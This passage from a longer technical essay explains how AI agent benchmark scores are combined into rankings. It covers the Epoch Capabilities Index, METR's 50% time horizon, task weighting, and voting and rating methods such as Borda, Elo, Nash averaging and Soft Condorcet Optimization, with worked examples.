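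None of the four is correct in general. A is better for users who can avoid task 3, and B is better for users who can't.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

All these averages require every agent to have attempted every task. This is rarely the case across benchmarks, because old benchmarks become too easy and new models are not tested on them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organization Epoch AI, avoids this requirement by fitting a statistical model. The ECI rates language models rather than particular agents and, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, combines 41 benchmarks.

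Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method from item response theory, a way of comparing students who sat different exams. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. This is an S-shaped logistic curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly the expected score rises from there. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once.

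Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML (slope 0.08), but only about 13 on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21). A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. The method would therefore give about the same rating to a model whose only known score was 59% on WeirdML and another whose only known score was 72% on ARC-AGI, even though they had never taken the same test.

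The units are a convention, because the predictions stay the same if you add the same number to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes one point a twentieth of the distance between those two models. Ho and colleagues had instead set the difficulty of an older benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65.

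The fit leaves out missing scores rather than counting them as zeros. In Ho and colleagues' data, 179 models and 38 benchmarks could have produced 6,802 scores, but only 1,324, about a fifth, existed. The method in effect assumes that a model would have done about as well on the other benchmarks as the curves predict. That is risky when developers choose which results to publish, so Epoch AI adds results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards. It also requires each model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90%, since scores near 0% or 100% provide little information.

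The most important modelling choice is to describe a model with a single number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability predicted on the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. They also cite Greg Burnham, who analysed nearly the same data and found a second dimension that he called "Claudiness", which means being strong at code but weak at vision and mathematics. A specialist model can have a low ECI and still be the best choice in its field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* addresses this by keeping the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimating a model's capability from benchmarks in one field.

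The choice of benchmarks also affects the scores. In Ho and colleagues' version, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its influence, even though the questions are the same. They also suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since few models do well enough on them to show where the curve rises. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a model's ECI can change slightly when other models' results are added, because the fit uses all the data together.

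### The 50% time horizon

METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, uses a similar curve but measures difficulty in human time. Skilled people do the tasks first, or METR estimates how long they would take. It then fits the agent's chance of success against the logarithm of that time:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t))),

where t is the time a person needs, β is the slope and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. Log h plays the part of capability and log t the part of difficulty. The horizon is a length of human work and has nothing to do with how long the agent itself runs.

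With natural logarithms and a slope of 1, the formula simplifies to h / (h + t). An agent with a one-hour horizon would then succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks, a third of two-hour tasks and a fifth of four-hour tasks. Users therefore can't rely on an agent with a one-hour horizon to complete a one-hour task.

The slope matters most when an agent is good enough to succeed on nearly everything in the test. Suppose that an agent succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks, so its odds are 4 to 1, and there are no longer tasks to try. To find the horizon, the evaluator has to assume how fast the odds fall as tasks get longer:

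| Each doubling of task length divides the odds by | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 3 | about 10 hours |
| 2 | 16 hours |
| 1.5 | about 43 hours |

Only results on longer tasks can narrow this down, and METR has few very long tasks. It considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In March 2026, a correction to its modelling lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, without any new agent runs. That change is small compared with the differences between generations of models, but large enough to matter when two recent models have similar horizons.

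### Do the units mean anything?

Most benchmark averages have no natural unit, so their trend lines may not show how fast agents are improving. If scores rose by 10 points last year and 20 this year, the rate of progress has not necessarily doubled, because the shape of the line may reflect little more than the mix of tasks.

Imagine three successive agents. The first solves only easy tasks, the second also solves medium ones, and the third solves everything. On a benchmark with 60 easy, 30 medium and 10 hard tasks, they score 60%, 90% and 100%, so progress seems to be slowing down. On one with 10 easy, 30 medium and 60 hard tasks, they score 10%, 40% and 100%, so progress seems to be speeding up. Both benchmarks rank the agents correctly, but we can't tell from either one whether the second improvement was bigger than the first.

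The reward formula can have the same effect within a single task. For most OWE-Bench tasks with an engineering bound, the reward is

ln(1 / (1 − p)) / ln 20,

where p is the share of the way from the baseline to the bound. Each time an agent halves the remaining gap, it gains 0.23. Agents that get 50%, 75% and 87.5% of the way therefore score 0.23, 0.46 and 0.69, which looks like steady progress. Had Cole and colleagues used p itself as the reward, the same results would look like a slowdown. There are good arguments for either formula, since the last stretch toward a physical limit is usually the hardest, but a user may care only about the time saved.

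Fitted scales partly address the objection. The ECI isn't capped at 100%, and it accounts for benchmark difficulty, so a cluster of easy tasks can't by itself make progress look fast. According to Epoch AI, a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. But that depends on the choice of a logistic curve. Someone could stretch the upper half of the scale, adjust every benchmark's curve to match, and still predict exactly the same scores. Epoch AI also cautions that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points.

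On their scale, Ho and colleagues found that the capabilities of leading models rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. The later rate was 1.95 times the earlier one, just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold for an acceleration. Their procedure also reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none, so they recommend it only as a prompt for further investigation. METR's data also suggest an acceleration in 2024, when the doubling time of the horizon fell from seven months to four. This agreement makes a real acceleration more likely, but the two measures are not independent. Both rely on tasks that suit automatic grading, and Ho and colleagues think their own benchmarks lean toward mathematics and reasoning. If models improved unusually fast at those kinds of task, both measures would show an acceleration.

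The time horizon comes closer to having a natural unit, because an hour of skilled work means something outside the test. A doubling of the horizon has a definite meaning for the tasks METR used, but it doesn't show whether those tasks resemble the work a company wants done, or whether going from one hour to two is as big a step as going from eight to sixteen. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale closely tracks the logarithm of the horizon (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Readers can therefore translate the scale's abstract units into hours, but those hours are only as representative as METR's tasks.

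The objection is therefore right about most averages of solved tasks, and about normalized scores like OWE-Bench's. Such numbers can support a ranking, with the reservations about ceilings above, but not a claim that progress has sped up or that agents are halfway to some goal. Often the raw results already had a useful unit before the designer put them on a common scale. On the concrete-building task, a construction firm would learn more from the average saving per building than from a task score of 0.4.

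## Choosing weights, and how far they decide the ranking

A weighted mean multiplies each task score by a weight and adds the results. Designers usually set the weights by asking how important each task is, but in a sum the weights determine how much gain on one task makes up for a loss on another. Suppose task 3 in the three-agent example has a weight of 0.40 and the other two tasks have 0.30 each. An agent that loses 0.04 on task 1 and gains 0.03 on task 3 then keeps the same aggregate score. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), from the OECD and the European Commission, warns of this mismatch between what people think weights mean and what they do. It is therefore better for designers to ask how large a gain on task 1 would make up for a loss of 0.1 on task 3.

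The answer can decide who wins. Let w be the weight of task 3, with the other two tasks sharing the rest equally:

| Weight of task 3 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.760 | 0.600 | 0.690 |
| 0.33 (equal weights) | 0.650 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 0.40 | 0.595 | 0.600 | 0.555 |
| 0.60 | 0.430 | 0.600 | 0.420 |

A's aggregate is 0.925 − 0.825w and B's is always 0.60, so A leads when w is below about 0.39. At w = 0.40, B leads by 0.600 to 0.595. C never comes first in this table, but if task 1 had a weight of 0.8 and the other tasks 0.1 each, C would come first with 0.88 to A's 0.86.

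### Weights that nobody chose

A plain average also has weights, though the designer may not have thought about them. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 94 tasks from seven companies into six occupational domains: human resources, software engineering and technology research with 11 tasks each, healthcare with 16, finance with 22 and procurement with 23. The aggregate score is the unweighted mean of the six domain scores, so each human-resources task counts for 1.5% of the total and each procurement task for 0.7%. An unweighted mean over all 94 tasks would weight every task equally, but procurement would then count for 24% of the total and human resources for 12%.

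Neither equal domain weights nor equal task weights are neutral, since each makes the other unequal. Equal domain weights seem better here because 20 of the 23 procurement tasks are the same kind of purchasing problem. Those 20 tasks make up 14% of the current aggregate, which weights domains equally, and would make up 21% if every task counted equally.

How much a component affects the ranking depends on the spread of its scores as well as its weight. In *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026), agents run a simulated online clothing store. Growth in the store's net assets counts for 70% of the score, reliable shipping and refunds for 20%, and continuity, the share of time periods the agent attended, for 10%. All seven models scored 1.000 for continuity, so it had no effect on their order. Net asset growth varied most and accounts for 87% of the gap between the best and worst models.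 Continuity is still useful because it penalizes agents that quit early. A small model that the team later trained in the same environment scored only 0.52 for continuity before that training.

Rescaling can also introduce a hidden weight. *FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on financial questions that require many calls to data tools, and averaged nine metrics with equal weight. Three metrics run from 0 to 1, and an AI judge rates the other six from 1 to 5. The published totals are consistent with dividing the ratings by 5, which makes the worst rating 0.2 and gives the judged metrics four-fifths of the range of the others. Rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1 would lower every total but leave the models in the same order. A larger problem is that two of the nine metrics reward brevity. Qwen-3.5-9B came last with a total of 0.412, and more than half of that came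 from full marks on these two metrics, which it got by making very few tool calls.

### Random weights on the Open LLM Leaderboard

Overlapping tasks are the hidden weight that is hardest to see, because they can have different names and subjects and still rank models the same way. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, measure the overlap with what they call effective dimensionality (ED). They take a table of scores, subtract each benchmark's mean, and split the remaining variation into independent components. If σᵢ is the size of the i-th component (its singular value), then

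ED = (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴.

With six benchmarks, ED is 6 if all six components share the variation equally and 1 if a single component explains all of it. Two components with shares of 90% and 10% give an ED of 1 / (0.9² + 0.1²) = 1.22.

Sha and Zhao applied this to version 2 of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged scores on six benchmarks. Across 4,576 models, the ED was 1.7. The clearest overlap was between BBH, a set of reasoning problems, and MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions in 14 subjects. Their rankings of the models had a correlation of 0.96, so a third of the weight in the average went to two benchmarks that were nearly the same measurement.

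To test how much the winner depended on the weights, Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 random sets of weights, with every combination equally likely. The top model differed from the published winner in 38% of the draws, and 23 models came first at least once. If the weights in the three-agent example are drawn the same way, A leads in about half of the draws, B in just over a third, and C in the rest.

The 38% comes from draws that are often extreme. On average, the heaviest of the six benchmarks gets 41% of the weight and the lightest less than 3%. When Sha and Zhao kept the weights close to equal, typically within about 5 percentage points, the leader changed in 12% of the draws. The data also come from older open models answering questions, not from current agents. The leaderboard has thousands of entries, so a rival just behind the leader is more likely than on a leaderboard of a dozen.

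Varied strengths among the top models explain the fragility better than redundancy, the cause Sha and Zhao give. Redundancy alone would make the ranking more stable, because if all six benchmarks ranked the models identically, no set of weights could change the order. Sha and Zhao also sorted the models by score and calculated the ED for 500 at a time. It fell to 1.4 among fairly strong models and rose again to 2.5 among the strongest, so the models competing for first place had more varied strengths than those just below them. The published leader was only 441st on the mathematics benchmark.

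### When new weights change the order

Agent A's lead over agent B is the weighted sum of its leads on the individual tasks:

D = Σ wᵢdᵢ,

where dᵢ is A's score minus B's on task i. Moving an amount of weight δ from task j to task i changes D by δ(dᵢ − dⱼ). The order is therefore easy to change when D is small and the tasks disagree about who is better. In the three-agent example, A leads B by 0.05. It is behind by 0.50 on task 3 and ahead by an average of 0.325 on the other two, so shifting 0.05 / 0.825 = 0.06 of the weight to task 3 is enough. If one agent is ahead on every task, no choice of weights can put it behind.

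Raghuvanshi and colleagues recalculated the StoreBench scores with reliability weighted at 40% instead of 20%, and again with net assets alone. The top four models and the last one kept their places both times. No weights for the three components could have moved them, because each of the top four beats every model below it on both net assets and reliability, and Muse Spark 1.2 is last on both. Only GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash can change places, and they do so when reliability's weight exceeds about 31%.

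A more prominent result, the human experts' narrow lead over the best model, depends more heavily on the weights. The experts scored 0.708 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.700. The experts were more reliable (0.944 to 0.852) but scored slightly lower on net assets (0.599 to 0.614), so DeepSeek would come first if reliability had a weight below about 13%. The published sensitivity table doesn't show this because it covers only the models. The choice of which human attempts to count matters even more, since using the earliest completed attempt at each task would lower the experts' mean to 0.656, behind two models.

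StoreBench also averages over 11 scenarios, and the team did not vary the scenario weights. DeepSeek and Claude Opus 4.8 each have the best score among the models on four scenarios. The four that Opus leads involve supply failures or a sudden fall in demand, and together they count for 36% of the average. If they counted for more than about 58%, Opus would lead overall. This is not evidence that Opus is the better agent, because these four scenarios were chosen after the results were known, but a retailer that expects such disruptions might reasonably use such weights.

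On FinTrace, Cao and colleagues tried leaving out one metric at a time, giving the four groups of metrics equal weight, and taking the median. The same three models stayed on top, and Kendall's τ, which compares the order of every pair of models, was at least 0.974. It is 1 if all pairs keep their order and −1 if all are reversed. The 13 models form 78 pairs, so 0.974 means that one pair changed places.

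That is strong evidence that small changes don't matter, but most of these alternatives stay close to equal weights. Leaving out one metric only raises the weight of each of the others from 11% to 12.5%. GPT-5.4 is third overall but has the best score for factually correct final answers, 3.00 out of 5. Claude Opus 4.6, which ranks first overall, scores 2.65. GPT-5.4 would overtake Opus if that metric made up about 48% of the total weight and the others shared the rest equally. Someone who needs correct figures and doesn't care how the agent found them might want such a weight, although Opus leads on the separate metric for overall answer quality.

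*RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) grades financial research reports by ten agents against questions drawn from expert reports. Questions that most experts address have a weight of 10, and less common ones that require deeper analysis have a weight of 20. Claude Opus 5.5 stayed first under five other weightings, though each reversed the order of between one and six of the 45 pairs of agents (τ between 0.96 and 0.73). Third and seventh place are only 1.5 points apart, so some reversals are to be expected. But when only the common questions were scored, GLM-5.3 came first, by 67.4 to 67.1.

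A lead that holds under different weights can still be due to luck in the choice of tasks. In RubricAtlas, Opus leads GLM by 2.0 points, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to 4.7, which includes zero. The effects of the weights and of the task sample have to be tested separately.

Leaving a task out is the same as giving it a weight of zero, and it often changes the ranking more than adjusting the weights of the remaining tasks. When Wang and colleagues kept only the questions covered by the one expert report behind each task, τ against the full ranking fell to 0.60, compared with 0.81 for random selections of the same size. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the best choice of four benchmarks gave a τ of 0.943 against the full ranking, and the worst gave 0.764.

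When two components strongly disagree, no weights give a total that represents both well. Sha and Zhao prove a limit for two scores with correlation ρ, each scaled to have the same spread. Added with equal weights, their sum has a correlation with each of them of

(1 + ρ) / √(2 + 2ρ) = √((1 + ρ) / 2),

and any other positive weights lower the correlation with one of the two. With ρ = 0.96 the limit is 0.99, so the total loses almost nothing. Among 188 well-known models, the rankings on the mathematics benchmark and on MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories, had a correlation of −0.64, for which the limit is 0.42. A reader would learn more from the two scores separately.

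### Tasks that are nearly copies

Suppose the designer of the three-agent example adds a fourth task that is almost the same as task 3. With equal weights, the two near-copies now carry half of the total weight. A falls from 0.65 to 0.51, and B takes the lead with 0.60, although the new task adds almost no information. Adding variants of existing tasks to a benchmark can therefore shift its weighting, and with it the ranking, without anyone intending the change.

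Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, propose that near-copies should share their weight. The designer first defines a distance between tasks, and a formula then turns the distances into weights. They set out the conditions that such a formula should meet:

- Every task has some weight.
- Tasks in symmetrical positions have equal weights.
- Nearly identical tasks have nearly equal weights.
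- A small change to the tasks changes the weights only slightly.
- Adding a near-copy hardly affects the weights of tasks that are far from it.

In the example, the two near-copies would split task 3's third of the total weight, each getting a sixth, and A would stay ahead with a score of 0.65.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that a stronger condition, under which a group of near-copies always keeps exactly the weight of the original task, conflicts with the other conditions. For example, suppose one task stands alone and three others form a tight group that gets half the weight. If the three are equally far apart, each should get 1/6. If two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, those two should count almost as one task, so they get 1/8 each and the third gets 1/4. But when all three are nearly identical, a tiny change is enough to turn one arrangement into the other, and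 the weights would have to jump. The weaker condition, which protects only distant tasks, avoids this. For Euclidean spaces, where each task is a point with coordinates and distances are measured in straight lines, Berriaud and Wattenhofer construct formulas that meet all five conditions.

Choosing the distance is hard, and Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave it to the designer. Subject labels are a poor guide to it. Sha and Zhao found that the 20 categories of a function-calling benchmark formed only seven groups, and that the mathematics and physics questions in MMLU-Pro ranked models almost identically (ρ = 0.99). BigCodeBench has a single label, practical coding, but contains about eight components distinguishable from chance.

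Distances based on scores have a different weakness in that they depend on which models took the test. The correlation of −0.64 between mathematics and MuSR becomes about +0.5 across all 4,576 models, where large models tend to be better at both. Two skills can also improve together for years until a new kind of model is much better at one than the other. If a user needs both physics and mathematics, current models being equally good at both is a weak reason to halve the weight of each.

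### Where weights can come from

Equal weights are simple and make it hard for a designer to favor a particular agent. They are a sensible default when nobody can justify other weights, provided the designer has decided whether to weight tasks, domains or components equally.

Expert weights can reflect knowledge that the scores do not contain. Lu and colleagues have experts weight the parts of each task, and the 70%, 20% and 10% weights in StoreBench are also a judgment about what matters in running a store. But experts may judge how important each score is, whereas the weights set how much gain in one score makes up for a loss in another. Asking experts to choose between pairs of imaginary agents, one better at shipping and the other at making money, would get closer to that trade-off.

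Weights based on use have the clearest meaning. If a company knows what share of its jobs belongs to each type, and each task score is the agent's chance of success on that type, the weighted mean is the share of all jobs the agent can be expected to complete. Jobs also differ in value. Lu and colleagues estimate that their 94 tasks represent 2,420 hours of professional work worth $154,000 to $231,000, and they report the value of the work each agent delivered alongside its average score. Such weights suit one user at one time, so they are better for choosing a product than for a public leaderboard.

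A designer can also derive weights from the scores themselves, but two such methods can have opposite effects. Clone-robust weights based on score correlations reduce the influence of correlated benchmarks. Weights from the largest component of the variation in scores usually increase their influence, because that component mostly reflects what the benchmarks have in common. The right choice depends on whether the evaluator wants broad coverage or a precise measure of one general ability, so it can't be determined from the data alone.

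### Reporting how much the weights matter

Designers should fix the weights before they see any results, as Wang and colleagues did, and publish every agent's score on every component. When the aggregate is a weighted sum, readers can then apply their own weights without rerunning the agents.

The alternative weightings should cover the range over which informed users disagree. Trying only weightings that are close to equal makes a ranking look more robust than it is, while drawing from every possible combination makes it look more fragile. The test should also vary the weights of tasks and domains, leave out each one in turn, and cover every comparison in the headline, including any with humans. Indexes that rank countries offer a model. For example, the methodology of the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) has separate parts for modelling choices, the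 uncertainty analysis, the sensitivity analysis and the effect of individual indicators.

A rank correlation is not enough by itself, because a change at the top counts no more than one at the bottom. When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro from the Open LLM Leaderboard, τ was still 0.946, but the leader dropped to fourth and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. Giving the weight at which each important pair changes places is more useful. For the three-agent example, the report could read: "A leads B by 0.05 with equal weights. B overtakes A if task 3 counts for more than 39% and the other two tasks share the rest equally. C can lead only if task 2 counts for less than 17%."

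## Ranking agents by votes and pairwise wins

A mean needs task scores on a common scale, and the choice of scale can decide who wins. Voting rules do without the scale. They treat each task as a voter that ranks the agents, and they use nothing but those rankings. In the three-agent example, the votes are:

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | C | A | B |
| Task 2 | A | C | B |
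| Task 3 | B | C | A |

Under pairwise majority, one agent beats another if it does better on more tasks. C beats A on tasks 1 and 3 and beats B on tasks 1 and 2, so it wins both contests by two tasks to one. Voting theorists call an agent that beats every other agent the Condorcet winner.

The Borda count gives an agent one point for each agent it outranks on each task. C gets 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 points, A gets 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 and B gets 0 + 0 + 2 = 2. The mean win rate divides these points by the number of comparisons, six per agent here, which gives 0.67 for C, 0.50 for A and 0.33 for B. The two methods rank agents in the same order whenever every agent has attempted every task. HELM, a large suite of tests for language models, ranks models by mean win rate.

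C therefore comes first under all three rules, although its mean score of 0.60 is below A's 0.65. It beats A by only 0.05 on each of tasks 1 and 3 and loses by 0.25 on task 2, but in a vote, two narrow wins count for more than one wide loss.

### Weak newcomers can change the winner

Suppose a weak agent D enters with scores of 0.50, 0.80 and 0.05, followed by a near-copy, E, with 0.49, 0.79 and 0.04. The Borda points become:

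| Agents in the ranking | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 | 2 | 4 | | |
| A, B, C, D | 6 | 4 | 6 | 2 | |
| A, B, C, D, E | 9 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 2 |

Adding D turns C's lead into a tie, and adding E turns the tie into a win for A, though the results of A and C have not changed. A gains three points when D enters because it outranks D on all three tasks. C gains only two because D beats it on task 2. E has the same effect. A developer who wanted A to win could therefore submit a few weakened versions of it. This would not work under pairwise majority, because C still beats A by two tasks to one however many other agents enter.

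In *Vote’n’Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues measured how often adding a system changes the order of those already ranked. They started with two random systems from a real leaderboard, added the others one at a time and counted the changes. With 30 systems on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the order changed about eight times under Borda and never under the mean score. It changed about three times under Copeland's rule, which ranks each agent by its majority wins minus its majority losses. Ranking by the number of tasks won instead of the mean score also moved the human baseline up 13 places, to second.

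The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that some trouble of this kind is unavoidable. With three or more candidates, no rule that uses only rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent order for every possible combination of votes.
- If every voter puts X above Y, the final order does too.
- No single voter always gets its way.
- The order of X and Y depends only on how each voter orders those two.

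The last condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, is the one that Borda and the mean win rate fail in the example. Pairwise majority meets it but fails the first condition. If three tasks rank the agents A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two tasks to one, so the pairwise results don't produce a ranking.

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) applies Arrow's impossibility theorem to benchmarks by treating tasks as voters. The theorem doesn't cover mean scores, because they depend on the sizes of the scores as well as the rankings. Adding an agent can't change the order of two other agents' mean scores as long as the baselines and ceilings stay fixed. It can change that order if the designer sets each ceiling at the best result so far.

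### Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings

Many leaderboards collect pairwise results and turn them into ratings. The Elo system, designed for chess, predicts the chance that agent i beats agent j as

1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400)),

where r is an agent's rating. A lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning, and 400 points means 91%. After each match the winner's rating rises by K × (1 − predicted chance), and the loser's falls by the same amount. With K = 32, a win between equals moves each rating by 16 points, while a win by a 400-point favorite moves them by only 3.

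The Bradley–Terry model uses the same curve, usually written as 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))), but a computer fits all the ratings at once by finding the values that make the observed results most likely. LMArena ranks language models this way. Visitors to its site enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that with the best-fitting Elo ratings, each agent's predicted total of wins equals its actual total. If all pairs meet equally often, the ratings therefore rank agents in the same order as their win rates, and this order likewise depends on which other agents have entered. If each task in the example counts as one match per pair, C is rated about 81 points above A, and A about 81 points above B. After D and E enter, A is rated above C.

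A single rating per agent also can't represent a cycle. Rock, paper and scissors all get the same rating, so Elo predicts an even chance for matches whose results are certain. Balduzzi and colleagues give a less artificial case from Go, with two versions of the program AlphaGo and a rival program called Zen:

| Result | Actual | Elo's prediction | Extended Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo with value network beats AlphaGo with policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
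| AlphaGo with policy network beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats AlphaGo with value network | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo identifies the wrong favorite in two of the three pairings. The extended version gives each program two more numbers, which can represent cyclic wins, and gets all three favorites right. But adding numbers nearly always improves the fit to known results, so this is only weak evidence that the extended version would predict new matches better.

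Elo can mispredict win rates even when there is no cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three agents, where A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. With equal numbers of matches, the best-fitting ratings give A a 78% chance of beating C. If ten copies of B enter, that prediction drops to about 63%, because the many close matches against B bring the ratings of A and C closer together.

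Uneven sampling distorts the ratings in the same way. If A and C each play a single B ten times as often as they play each other, the fit is identical to the one with ten copies of B. In a cycle, the match schedule can even determine which agent ranks first. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. Equal numbers of matches produce a three-way tie, but if A and B meet ten times as often as the other pairs, A comes first. Extra matches between B and C would put B first instead.

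LMArena deliberately samples some pairs of models more often than others, because votes on those pairs are more informative about the ratings. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes LMArena's correction, which divides the weight of each vote by the probability of drawing that pair. This removes the effect of uneven sampling, but it does not correct for copies of a model, since each copy counts as a separate model.

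### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to keep copies of tasks or agents from distorting the ratings. The method sets up a game in which one player picks an agent to get a high score and an opponent picks a task to get a low one. Both can choose at random, with any probabilities. The opponent's best mix of tasks supplies the weights for averaging each agent's scores, and if several mixes are equally good, the method uses the most evenly spread one. A copy of a task only splits that task's weight, so it changes no agent's rating, and a copy of an agent gives the first player no new option.

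In the three-agent example, the opponent raises the weight of task 3 to 0.39, where A loses its lead and ties with B at 0.60, while C scores 0.56. When Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to Atari games, human players tied with the best programs, which had seemed well ahead of humans on average.

The opponent's search for weaknesses can also concentrate the weight on a few tasks, which is the method's main problem. When Lanctot and colleagues ran it on eight programs and 54 Atari games, only four games received any weight, and four programs tied for first place. After they added human scores and a program that played at random, there was a different four-way tie, again based on four games, only one of which was among the original four. On AgentBench, a set of eight tasks for language-model agents, 86.5% of the weight went to web shopping, the only task on which GPT-4 was not first.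 As a result, GPT-4 tied with the much weaker GPT-3.5-turbo.

Such weights might suit a user who expects the worst possible mix of jobs. A user who knows the actual mix cannot include it in the calculation, because doubling a task's importance is the same as adding a copy of the task, and copies don't affect the result. Nash averaging also needs scores on a common scale. Without one, all the weight in the Atari test would have gone to a skiing game with large negative scores.

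### Voting-as-Evaluation

Lanctot and colleagues' alternative, Voting-as-Evaluation, returns to rankings and lets the evaluator set the task weights. They compare nine voting rules, mainly by whether each guarantees that a Condorcet winner comes first, that near-copies of an agent don't affect the order of the rest, and that an agent that wins on two separate sets of tasks also wins on the combined set.

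Borda guarantees that an agent that wins on two separate sets of tasks also wins on the combined set, but it can miss the Condorcet winner, and adding copies of an agent can change its result. Two more elaborate rules, ranked pairs and Schulze, avoid both problems but lack Borda's guarantee about combined sets. No rule that always names a single winner can guarantee both that the Condorcet winner wins when one exists and that results agree across sets of tasks. An evaluator therefore has to give up one of these guarantees or accept a rule that sometimes gives each agent a probability of winning instead of naming one winner.

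Lanctot and colleagues favor a rule of that kind, called maximal lotteries, which has all three properties. It assigns probabilities to the agents so that no other assignment would beat them on average, with each contest scored by its majority margin. A Condorcet winner gets a probability of 1, as C does in the example. In an evenly balanced cycle of three, each agent gets 1/3. To produce a full ranking, the evaluator removes the agents with nonzero probability and repeats the calculation for the rest. According to *Deviation Ratings* (2025), Nash averaging is a rediscovery of this method that extends it from majority margins to other payoffs.

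All nine rules put Rainbow first on the Atari games and GPT-4 first on AgentBench. The eight Atari programs finished in a different order in each of the 54 games, but only A3C changed position relative to the others from rule to rule. It was second by number of games won and fourth or fifth under most other rules. Adding the random player and the human scores left the order of the original eight nearly unchanged, unlike with Nash averaging.

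Lower in the ranking, a vote can separate agents with nearly equal average scores. Two older models, text-davinci-002 and text-bison-001, had almost the same overall score on AgentBench, but text-davinci-002 did better on more of the tasks.

Lanctot and colleagues also used the rules to predict the finishing orders of 3,000 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, from about 28,000 other games. Each game counted as one vote that ranked its players. Copeland's rule predicted best, ahead of Elo, while Borda did worse than Elo. Theoretical guarantees were little help in choosing a method here, because Copeland's rule has no protection against copies and maximal lotteries would have needed a table of nearly three billion pairs of players.

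### Soft Condorcet Optimization

Most voting rules assume that each voter ranks every agent. When agents have attempted different tasks, an agent can collect more Borda points simply because it attempted more of them. In *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2025) designed a method that accepts incomplete results and looks for the order with the fewest disagreements with the votes. If two tasks rank three agents A-B-C and three tasks rank them C-A-B, the order C-A-B has four disagreements, because each of the first two tasks puts both A and B above C. The order A-C-B has five.

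C is the Condorcet winner because it beats each rival on three tasks and loses on two. But Elo ranks A first because A wins seven of its ten pairwise comparisons and C wins only six.

Checking every possible order takes too long with many agents. Soft Condorcet Optimization instead gives each agent a rating θ and minimizes

Σ N(a, b) / (1 + e^((θₐ − θ_b)/τ)),

where N(a, b) is the number of votes that place a above b, the sum runs over all ordered pairs, and τ sets how sharply the curve rises. Each vote on a pair adds nearly 0 when the ratings clearly agree with it and nearly 1 when they clearly disagree, so the sum approximates a count of disagreements. Bradley–Terry's penalty for a surprising result has no upper limit, which is why it gives A so much credit for winning all five comparisons with B.

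Lanctot and colleagues prove that a Condorcet winner gets the highest possible rating if the computer finds the function's true minimum. The function has more than one low point, so the computer may get stuck at the wrong one. On 12,680 sets of votes from elections, sports and other sources, the method ranked the Condorcet winner first in 92% to 100% of cases with up to 500 candidates, depending on the number of candidates. The rate fell to 56% with more than 500.

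The evidence for the method is strongest when data are scarce. In simulated tournaments among 20 agents with known skill, it came closest to the true order when at least 59% of the pairs had never met. On a new split of the Diplomacy games, it misordered an average of 8.10 of the 21 pairs of players in each game, against 8.34 for both Elo and Copeland's rule, an improvement of about one percentage point. Lanctot and colleagues took the 8.10 from the point in training where test error was lowest, before it rose again. A variant with a different penalty reached 8.05, but it doesn't guarantee first place to a Condorcet winner, and in the five-task example it chose A.

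The method also has no guarantee against copies. It approximates the Kemeny–Young rule, which Lanctot and colleagues do not list among the rules that are safe from copies.

### Diverse tasks make rankings less stable

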